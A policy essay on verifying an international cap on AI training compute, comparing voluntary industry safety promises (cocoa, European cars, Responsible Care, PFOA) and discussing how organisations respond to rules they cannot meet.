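Inspectors cannot count the copies of a model, because two terabytes of weights fit on a drive the size of a phone and a stored copy uses no electricity that would reveal it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ operations, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using these models.

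They would instead ban large amounts of further training on existing models, which they consider feasible. But the limit of $10^{23}$ operations would be hard to enforce, because about 29 chips could perform that many in 100 days, and such a cluster is well below the size that intelligence services can reliably find.

Dangerous uses of an existing model would be even harder to detect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote, reasonably at the time, that existing models did not obviously seem able to do research that would advance superintelligence much. By November 2026, Anthropic expected to build models that met its threshold for automated AI research. A treaty signed now would probably need rules on how people used existing models, and inspectors would have to examine the models' work as well as count operations.

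Research leaves even less evidence for inspectors to find. One good idea can advance AI as much as years of adding chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about seven. The draft would have inspectors interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This has some chance of working, because the leading AI companies had only about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and perhaps a few hundred of them were critical. But researchers can keep ideas from inspectors, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

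Even a welcome inspector may struggle to reach a firm conclusion. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published version because it might help competitors. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory would have to expect less access than METR had.

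A government can keep a promise to stop funding and publishing certain research, and can give fairly good evidence that it has, but a promise that nobody within its borders will do such research is only a statement of intent.

### How quickly a compute cap wears out

The difficulty of finding small clusters would matter less if dangerous models always needed large ones. If a training run needs $C$ operations, each chip performs $r$ useful operations per second and the run lasts $t$ seconds, the number of chips is

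$$N = \frac{C}{r\,t}$$

An H100 performs roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second during training. Completing a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore takes about 29,000 chips, enough to fill a data centre that intelligence services could probably find.

As developers improve their algorithms, they can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume that the number needed each year is a third of the previous year's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that it is about a sixth.

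| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if it rises sixfold each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 |

At the faster rate, a model that needs a large data centre today would need about 800 chips in two years. A government could divide these into 50 groups of 16, each small enough to escape registration. Linking the groups to train a model would break the treaty, and the training would be slow, but inspectors would have no list of places to visit.

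The faster rate may exaggerate the problem for small runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a very large run four times as efficient but a small one only 1.1 times as efficient. A violator with a few hundred chips might therefore benefit much less than a company with a hundred thousand.

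### Kaplan's figures

Figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 suggest that compute caps already miss capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Outsiders had generally estimated more.

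Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, like the one in California's Senate Bill 53, could miss capable models if regulators used it alone, and that relying on it meant the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That expected burden makes the recommendation more credible.

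Kaplan's figures are less of a problem for the draft treaty's much lower cap of $10^{24}$ operations, because a model that took somewhat less than $10^{26}$ would still be far above it. But a lower cap is harder to enforce, because a run of $10^{25}$ operations needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days and a run of $10^{24}$ needs only 290. The figures therefore give governments a reason to choose lower caps, which cover clusters that inspectors are less likely to find.

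backslashN started a discussion about the worry that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous, or might soon be. The Plan A proposal had assumed that developers could safely publish their new algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that one of Anthropic's most capable models had taken about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, and that newer methods might reduce this to $10^{26}$. If he is right, a violator would still need tens of thousands of today's chips to train a model that good.

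The size of a single training run also understates what it takes to reach the frontier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing, as an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $140 million, or 0.35% of that annual spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for the experiments that make such an efficient run possible. A government starting from nothing would need a large and visible programme to repeat those experiments, but one that had stolen the methods could go straight to the final run.

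### What random inspections would catch

Inspectors cannot watch every registered site all the time, so they might choose some at random. If a fraction $f$ of sites are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit $n$ of them and recognise every breach they see, their chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 2% of sites are in breach, inspectors who make 50 visits will find at least one breach about 64% of the time. They would need 149 visits to raise this to 95%. If they recognised only half of the breaches at the sites they visited, they would find at least one in 50 visits only about 40% of the time.

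These odds assume that many sites are cheating. If only one of a thousand registered sites is in breach, 50 random visits have a 5% chance of including it, and a government may need only one such site. Random visits also cannot find a site missing from the register. Inspectors would have to rely on intelligence services and informants to find unregistered sites, and the draft allows inspectors to demand access to suspicious places.

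Repeated visits help if the violation lasts. Four independent rounds of inspection, each with a 64% chance of finding a breach, would find at least one about 98% of the time. But inspectors who came every three months might get only one chance to catch a run that lasted 100 days.

### The case for a cap

Supporters of a cap can reply that detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating. Suppose a government gains $G$ if it cheats successfully, loses $L$ if inspectors catch it, and faces a probability $d$ of being caught. It has no reason to cheat as long as

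$$d\,L \geq (1 - d)\,G$$

With a 64% chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 1.75 times the penalty. At 95%, the prize would have to be worth more than 19 times the penalty. The risk of detection is therefore a strong deterrent when the prize is a modest military advantage. It is a weaker deterrent for superintelligence, because a government that expected to dominate the world if it succeeded might accept very poor odds. A government that shared the fears of Scher and colleagues would see no prize, since it would expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

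Supporters also point to the concentrated supply of chips. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a violator would need to replace any hidden stock, and inspectors at the factories would make that difficult. Kaplan has disclosed how little computing power some of Anthropic's models needed, but still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Governments could also lower the cap as algorithms improved. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, but keeping it lower after that would require approval from both the United States and China. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a cap of $10^{24}$ operations would have to fall to $10^{22}$ in about two and a half years to block the same models. Sixteen unregistered H100s could perform $10^{22}$ operations in a week. The registration limit would therefore have to fall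 too, and inspectors would eventually have to look for computers that ordinary people own.

The draft bans research on algorithms to prevent this. Suppose inspectors can find any cluster of more than 1,000 chips. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold each year, they could prevent anyone from secretly repeating today's runs of $10^{26}$ operations, but only for about two years. If it triples each year, they would have three years. If a research ban slowed the improvement to 50% a year, they would have more than eight years. How long the cap works therefore depends mostly on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

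## What became of safety promises in other industries

No treaty limits AI training yet, so most AI safety promises are voluntary ones made by companies. Companies in other industries have made voluntary promises for decades, and outsiders have measured the results of some of the older ones. Chocolate companies promised to end the worst child labour on cocoa farms, and European carmakers promised to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care, and eight companies promised to phase out PFOA, a long-lasting chemical used to make non-stick coatings.

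| Programme | Target | Who controlled the means | Measure of progress | Threat | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocoa, 2001 | End the worst child labour by 2005; later, cut it by 70% by 2020 | Mostly farming families and local governments | Household surveys about every five years | A US labelling law | Child labour rose from 31% to 45% of children in farming households, 2008 to 2019 |
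| Cars, 1998 | Average of 140 g of CO2 per km by 2008 | Carmakers, though buyers chose the cars | Official tests, averaged across the group | European legislation | 152.3 g in 2008 |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Adopt management codes, with no figure for pollution | Chemical companies | Companies' own assessments | Expulsion from the trade association | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
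| PFOA, 2006 | Cut by 95% by 2010; work towards elimination by 2015 | The eight companies | Yearly public figures for each company | Regulation and penalties | Four of eight met the 2010 goal; all eight reported meeting the programme's goals by 2015 |

### Cocoa farms that the companies did not run

In June 2001, after reports of trafficked children on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, the US House of Representatives voted 291 to 115 to fund "slave free" labels for chocolate, according to *The Cocoa Protocol* (2008) by the campaign group ILRF. That autumn the industry signed the Harkin-Engel Protocol. The two members of Congress behind it, for whom it was named, had demanded a plan with deadlines for eliminating the worst forms of child labour throughout the industry's chain of production, according to the Congressional Record (2002). The Protocol was not legally binding, but Representative Eliot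 Engel threatened to bring the legislation back if the industry missed its deadlines, according to Wikipedia's *Harkin–Engel Protocol*.

The chocolate industry missed deadlines in 2005, 2008 and 2010 (Whoriskey 2020, *Much of the world's chocolate supply relies on more than a million*). The promise also kept changing. In 2005 the companies promised a certification system covering half of the cocoa-farming sector by July 2008. They then aimed for independently verified certification of the whole sector by the end of 2010 but were still far from that goal, according to a report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oversight of public and private initiatives*.

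In 2010 the *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* set a new goal of reducing the worst forms of child labour by 70% by 2020, through "joint efforts by key stakeholders". Because so many parties shared the responsibility, it would be hard to say who had broken the promise if the goal was missed.

The 70% reduction did not happen. For the 2018–19 season, NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed 2,809 heads of household and 5,552 children in the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. PAEPARD (2020), an African-European agricultural research partnership, reports that 38% of children in farming households in Côte d'Ivoire and 55% in Ghana were doing child labour in cocoa. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reports that the share for the two countries together had risen from 31% to 45% since 2008. A 70% reduction would have brought it to about 9%.

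NORC estimated that 1.56 million children were working, 95% of them in hazardous work (ConfectioneryNews, *NORC final report released*, 2020). Hazardous work includes using machetes, carrying heavy loads and handling pesticides.

NORC's *Increase In Hazardous Child Labor In Cocoa Production* (2020) reports that hazardous child labour rose by 13 percentage points over ten years, during which cocoa production grew by 62%, but found no such rise over the last five years. The researchers think that measures such as building schools may be working. Production also grew much more slowly in those five years, by 14%, so the measures may be only part of the reason.

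The chocolate companies could not order the change they had promised, because most cocoa comes from small family farms and passes through several traders before it reaches a factory. DW Akademie's *Cocoa farming, cheap chocolate and child labor* (2020) explains that many parents put their children to work because they are too poor to hire farm hands. Farming also spread into areas where monitoring was weak and few people knew the law, according to a NORC researcher quoted in yumda's *Increase In Hazardous Child Labor In Cocoa Production*.

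The companies would also have had trouble seeing what happened on the farms. If a child does hazardous work on 30 days a year, an inspector who arrives unannounced on a random day has about an 8% chance of seeing it. NORC avoided this problem by interviewing families, but its survey gives a rate for a whole region and does not show which company bought cocoa from which farm.

To reduce child labour, the companies could still have paid more for cocoa, or paid for schools and monitoring in a stated number of villages, and an accountant could have checked that they did. They probably could not have ended the worst child labour across two countries in four years, however much they spent. Nobody knows how much they could have achieved by 2020 if they had tried as hard as they could.

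### A shared target for European cars

Carmakers had much more control over whether they kept their promise. In July 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, committed its members to an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for the new cars they sold in the European Union in 2008, down from 186 grams in 1995. According to the commitment, which is annexed to the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), the companies would meet the target mainly through better technology, especially direct-injection petrol and diesel engines. The Commission said it would consider binding legislation if they failed.

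The European carmakers missed their 2008 target of 140 grams. ACEA's average that year was 152.3 grams, a little under three-quarters of the promised reduction, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). Japanese and Korean carmakers had promised to reach 140 grams a year later, and came close with 142.6 and 141.8. But both groups were about level with the Europeans in 2008, and they benefited from the extra year because the recession led people to buy smaller cars in 2009.

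The agreement included an early warning, but its threshold was too lenient. ACEA had estimated that its average would be between 165 and 170 grams in 2003, and the Commission promised a thorough review if the average was higher. The actual figure was 162.5 grams, below that range. To reach 140 grams by 2008, ACEA still had to cut its average by 4.5 grams a year, about twice the rate it had managed since 2000. It had always expected progress to speed up later, but the average fell by less than 3 grams in total over the next three years.

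The target also applied to the group as a whole. Each company had agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute, and the Commission had agreed not to name individual companies' results in its official reports. If a company that sold a tenth of the group's cars bore the whole cost of reducing its own average by 20 grams, the group's average would fall by only 2 grams, and its competitors would share the credit.

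According to EUbusiness, new cars became significantly bigger and more powerful between 1995 and 2004, which offset some of the gains from better engines. Carmakers could fairly say that they did not choose which cars people bought, but they did decide which cars to design and advertise, and how to price them. They could probably have met the target by selling smaller or less powerful cars, at some cost to their profits.

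The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose legislation. That October, Chris Davies, the member of the European Parliament responsible for its report on the subject, complained that the failure had been evident for about five years (European Parliament, 2007). The regulation, adopted in 2009, set an average of 130 grams for new cars and gave each manufacturer its own target, with higher limits for heavier cars. According to IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the limit applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. The regulation also set a target of 95 grams from 2020.

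ACEA's average fell by about 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, and by about 4.9 grams a year over the next three years. The threat of legislation probably helped. *How Clean are Europe's Cars* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says that carmakers introduced fuel-saving models in 2008 in response to the coming law, but also to record oil prices and new emissions-based taxes. Those other causes and the recession make it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the law.

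In its assessment of the options for legislation, the European Commission (2007) nevertheless concluded that the carmakers' voluntary commitments had delivered most of the reduction up to then, while labels and taxes had done very little.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One practice was an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but the code did not say how large the reduction had to be, so a company could have complied by making a trivial one.

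Companies assessed their own progress each year, with no requirement for outside review. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution anyway. By law, American factories above a certain size have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how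 far each plant was above or below that.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had the most to gain from the cover that membership provided. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement.

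A second test controlled for lasting differences between companies that the data did not capture. Non-members still did better, but the difference was no longer significant. This test is weak because only the few companies that joined or left during the period provide information about the effect of membership. There is therefore good evidence that membership brought no large improvement, but it doesn't establish that membership made companies worse.

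The industry reduced its toxic releases by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox found that after Responsible Care began, the yearly reduction was about 11 percentage points larger than before among non-members, but only about 2 points larger among members. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their pollution more fully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

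Critics' complaints led to changes. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry said it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that later research "seems to suggest" the reforms worked. Members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing their output of toxic chemicals.

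This is encouraging, particularly from someone whose earlier study was so critical. But it does not separate the effect of outside checks from that of the other reforms, or show how much either reduced members' pollution.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected reputations. King reports that it raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern, and Barnett and King found that it reduced spillovers from members to the rest of the industry. Such a programme can therefore benefit a company without helping the people who live near its factories.

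### Eight companies and one chemical

PFOA stays in the environment and in people's blood for years, and it harmed laboratory animals. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $10.25 million over alleged violations involving the chemical. This was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained under an environmental law (EPA, 2005). The next month the EPA invited DuPont and seven other companies to join a voluntary programme, and all eight accepted.

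EPA's *2010/15 PFOA Stewardship Program* asked companies to "commit to achieve" a 95% reduction by 2010, compared with 2000, in both their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals and the amounts in their products. By 2015 they were to be "working toward" elimination. The agency conceded that cost and technology might make complete elimination impossible, so it asked companies to commit to a result only for the reduction, which it thought was feasible.

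Each company had to publish its progress every year, for both its US and worldwide business, and give the agency more detailed figures in confidence. The companies also agreed to help develop reliable ways to measure the chemicals.

According to ISHN's *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*, only four of the eight companies met the 95% reduction goal for 2010: Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis. Among the other four, Arkema had reduced its American emissions by 83%, and Asahi had reduced its emissions abroad of chemicals that break down into PFOA by 72%, while BASF's had increased (EPA, 2016). ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations* says that, according to EPA, all eight had met the goal by 2010, but EPA's tables contradict this.

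The late companies caught up, with BASF meeting the programme's goals in 2012 and Clariant in 2013. By the end of 2015, all eight companies had reported success (EPA, 2017). EPA words this carefully in its *Fact Sheet*, which says that the companies "state that they met" the goals.

Blood tests provide some independent evidence. According to *Urine-to-Blood Partitioning of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in Human Biomonitoring*, the average level of PFOA in Americans' blood fell by 74% between 1999–2000 and 2017–2020. The programme cannot have caused all of this decline, because it began several years into the period. The average level of PFNA, a closely related chemical that the programme also covered, fell by only 16%.

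The companies could keep this promise largely because they owned the factories and could make something else. Most stopped making and importing PFOA and the related chemicals and switched to alternatives, and the rest left the business. Industry had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals by the time of the 2010 results. The eight companies also made most of the world's supply, so the agency had only a few boards to persuade, and it had just shown that it would punish one of them.

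The promise did not require the replacements to be safe. E&E News' *EPA deems 'forever chemical' haunting N.C. toxic to humans* reports that GenX, DuPont's replacement for PFOA, turned up in the Cape Fear River, a source of drinking water in North Carolina. A 2019 court order required Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's business, to cut its GenX air emissions by 99.9% and provide clean water to people with contaminated wells, according to the *Chemours Consent Order* page from NC DEQ, the state's environmental regulator. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment* noted that levels of another short-chain chemical were already rising in water and air by 2011.

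The programme also left out other manufacturers, existing stocks and many imported goods. *Global Disparities in the Regulation of PFASs* describes a noticeable rise in China's production and use of some chemicals of this type while the eight companies were phasing out theirs. The Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on long-lasting pollutants, added PFOA to its list in 2019, according to *HFPO-DA and Other PFAS in Air Downwind of a Fluoropolymer Production Plant*.

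### What separated the PFOA promise from the others

The cocoa industry failed largely because it did not control the means of keeping its promise, but this cannot explain the failure of Responsible Care, whose members ran their own plants. The PFOA programme is a useful comparison because both programmes involved chemical companies, including DuPont. In the PFOA programme, each company had a numerical target and published its own results, whereas Responsible Care's members set their own targets and graded themselves. The comparison is imperfect because it is much easier to stop making one family of chemicals than to reduce every kind of pollution from a factory.

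Threats seem to work better when somebody carries them out. Congress did not impose the chocolate label even after the industry had missed three deadlines, whereas carmakers improved faster once legislation was clearly on its way. King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which another study had judged highly successful. The institute twice gave its assessments of a member to the nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

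Of the four cases, only the PFOA programme largely met its targets, and it had nearly every advantage: few companies, control of the factories, available substitutes, a separate target for each company and a regulator that had just imposed a record penalty. Four cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most, or whether the companies needed several of them. These programmes are also well known partly because they were large or controversial, so they are weak evidence of how often voluntary promises succeed.

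The wording of the promises also affects the comparison. Carmakers missed an ambitious target but still reduced emissions by about 18% in 13 years. The PFOA companies had promised only to work towards elimination, and members of Responsible Care promised so little about pollution that they could hardly fail to comply.

The cases are better at showing which conditions are not enough for a promise to be kept. Cocoa shows that public deadlines and a threatened law are not enough when other people control the means of keeping the promise, and Responsible Care shows that controlling those means is not enough either. An AI company that publishes its model weights and promises that nobody will misuse them is much like the chocolate companies, because it no longer controls what users do. A company that promises its own filters will block 95% of a published set of attacks is closer to the PFOA companies,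 if it publishes the results.

A company can keep a safety promise by switching to a substitute that may carry similar risks. Chemical companies kept their promise to phase out PFOA partly by switching to GenX, a related chemical. Similarly, more efficient algorithms could undermine a cap on training compute by letting companies train more capable models without exceeding it.

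## What happens to a norm that cannot be obeyed

The chocolate companies promised to end the worst child labour on cocoa farms within four years, which they probably could not have done. Many philosophers would say they therefore never had a duty to do it. This view rests on the principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, which means that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do.

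The principle that "ought" implies "can" excuses less than it seems to. In *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'* (1984), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines that Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six, but goes to a film at five, which makes the meeting impossible. It would be strange to say that the film released Adams from his promise. Defenders of the principle reply that Adams went wrong at five, when he could still have skipped the film. On either view he is to blame, and so is a company that promises a safeguard for its future models, does no work on it for three years and then runs out of time. A company that could never have kept its promise may have no duty to deliver, but it still misled the people who believed it.

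The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller applied a similar idea to law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he tells the story of King Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. One of Rex's codes cuts the time for answering a royal summons from ten days to ten seconds. Fuller thought the purpose of law was to guide conduct by rules, and nobody can be guided by a rule they can't follow. In his view, a system that failed completely in any of the eight ways would not be a legal system.

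The standard objection is that people can be guided by an ideal they will never reach. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted the goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Few people expect Sweden to reach it, but the goal gives road engineers a reason to prefer a roundabout to a crossroads. Swedish road deaths fell by more than half over the next two decades, though they also fell in many countries without such a goal.

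Fuller anticipated this objection. He wrote that a good teacher often asks for more than the pupils can give, and can then congratulate them on what they achieved. But an official who finds everyone in breach of a law has to either punish people for something they could not help or ignore the breaches, which weakens respect for the law. An unattainable goal is therefore much less of a problem when nobody has to decide whether someone has broken it. This is a point in favour of Anthropic's 2026 decision to separate its goals from its commitments.

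When a rule is too demanding, governments and companies are more likely to reinterpret it, comply only on paper, cheat, or get the deadline moved than to announce that they are breaking it.

### Reinterpretation

In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a missile defence system in space. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, on the traditional reading that Congress insisted on, banned tests of such a system's "components". *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the Defense Department responded by setting up a legal unit to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. The unit satisfied itself that the items tested could not work as components, usually because they had too little power or some other limitation that outsiders might not be able to see.

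The lawyers applied their rules conscientiously, and the administration maintained that it had obeyed the treaty. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

Trade lawyers in the Nixon administration had been just as inventive when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition. The international trade agreement of the time prohibited import quotas, so the lawyers devised a "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers limited their own sales to the United States. Officially there was no quota, though the producers may well have expected one if they refused.

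When a company reinterprets a rule, the rule survives in name, but outsiders are left to argue about what it means. OpenAI published its interpretation of its framework in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the Midas Project could contest it. A company that kept its interpretation private would be harder to challenge.

### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt policies because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not the policies help with the work. If following a policy would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff carry on as before.

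Guatemala is an extreme case. According to *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005), it ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982, when its government was reportedly imprisoning and murdering people for political reasons. It had ratified all six main treaties by 1992, yet the violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. A government can stop its own soldiers from murdering people more easily than it can give everyone decent housing, so the violations were at least partly a failure of will.

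*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) describes another kind of decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little for its stated purpose. Whaling is a good example. Chayes and Chayes note that the members of the international whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

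An auditor can identify a policy that exists only on paper by checking whether anyone follows it. But the whaling fleets would have passed that audit, and so would an AI company that ran the tests and produced the reports it had promised, even if this work did nothing to make its models safer.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

In 2005 Volkswagen decided to promote diesel cars on a large scale in the United States. New American limits on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, were about a quarter of what Europe would allow diesel cars in 2009. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls at full strength only during it.

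Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem in 2014 by measuring the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

There is good evidence that the engineers thought they could not meet the limit on the terms they had been given. In the statement of facts filed with its January 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen agreed that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that both met the American limit and attracted enough customers. In December 2015 the company had said that it initially proved impossible to meet the limit legally "within the required timeframe and budget". Volkswagen had an interest in presenting a fraud as an engineering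 problem, but prosecutors accepted much the same account.

The BMW suggests that the limit could be met, at least in a larger and more expensive car, and neither statement describes it as technically impossible. One way to meet it was to inject a urea solution into the exhaust, which required an extra tank that drivers would have to keep filled. Volkswagen used this system in later models, but admitted that the software still injected less of the solution on the road than in the test. The company's difficulties therefore better explain why the cheating began than why it continued.

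Volkswagen's managers could have raised the budget, delayed the launch or given up on selling diesels in America, so the company was able to obey the law. The engineers could do none of those things, and with the engine, date and budget fixed, their task may well have been impossible. A company can put its AI safety staff in the same position by publicly promising a safeguard and then giving them too little time or computing power to build it. Some may refuse or complain, but others may find a way to pass the test without building the safeguard.

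### The European Union's postponement

The European Union dealt with its own difficulty openly, by postponing the deadline. Under the AI Act, companies that make high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, must meet requirements including risk management and human oversight. According to the law firm CMS, these rules were due to apply to standalone systems from 2 August 2026. The law that postponed them came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

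The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to write. The standards were due by August 2025 but slipped to 2026, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a standard if an earlier consultation went well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". Even so, they adopted a key standard, on quality management, only on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*), which left companies three weeks to apply it.

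The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies and the arrangements for assessing their systems. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

A heavier burden does not make compliance impossible. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but it may show compliance in another way, and most makers of standalone high-risk systems can assess their own products. However, without a standard to follow, makers of certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an approved outside body to assess them. A company that could find neither a standard nor an assessor would have had no lawful way to sell its product. The original deadline might therefore have been impossible for a few companies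 to meet, though for most it was expensive and uncertain.

The European Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules only once standards or other support tools were available. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, explains that a transition period would then have begun, with 2 December 2027 as the latest start for standalone systems. Companies would not have had to comply before they had the tools to do so. But companies help write the standards, so some would have had a reason to delay them.

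The final law uses fixed dates, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Lawmakers also softened a duty that already applied by requiring effort instead of a result. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must only take measures to support this.

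Openly postponing a rule is more honest than secretly reinterpreting it, and it leaves the rule in place. But it also rewards companies that did nothing to prepare, and they may expect the next deadline to move too.

### Whether one dead rule weakens others

Fuller worried that officials who ignore one rule weaken respect for all of them. The best-known evidence comes from field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen, which Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg reported in *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008). In one, the researchers partly closed off the entrance to a car park with a fence. One sign told people not to go through the gap, and another told them not to lock bicycles to the fence. 27% of people went through the gap when four bicycles stood near the fence but were not locked to it, compared with 82% when the bicycles were locked to the fence, visibly breaking the other rule.

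In another experiment, an envelope visibly containing a five-euro note stuck out of a letterbox. When the letterbox was clean, 13% of passers-by stole the envelope, and when it was covered in graffiti, 27% did. Janice Nadler similarly found in *Flouting the Law* (2005) that people who had read about laws they considered unjust said they were more willing to break unrelated ones.

None of these rules was impossible to obey, and strangers in a street are very different from a board of directors with lawyers. Governments' record is also mixed. Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the submarine protocol of 1936 during the Second World War, but did not use poison gas against one another's armies. Fear of retaliation probably protected the gas ban more than respect for law did. Ignoring one AI commitment plausibly makes others easier to ignore, but nobody seems to have tested this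 on companies.

### A law that demanded the impossible and mostly got it

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is the most famous case for setting requirements that nobody can yet meet. Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car on the market could meet these limits. A rule that deliberately demands more than existing technology can deliver is called technology-forcing.

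Congress let the EPA grant a one-year extension if the technology was unavailable and the manufacturers had made a good-faith effort. Several manufacturers asked for one in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, refused.

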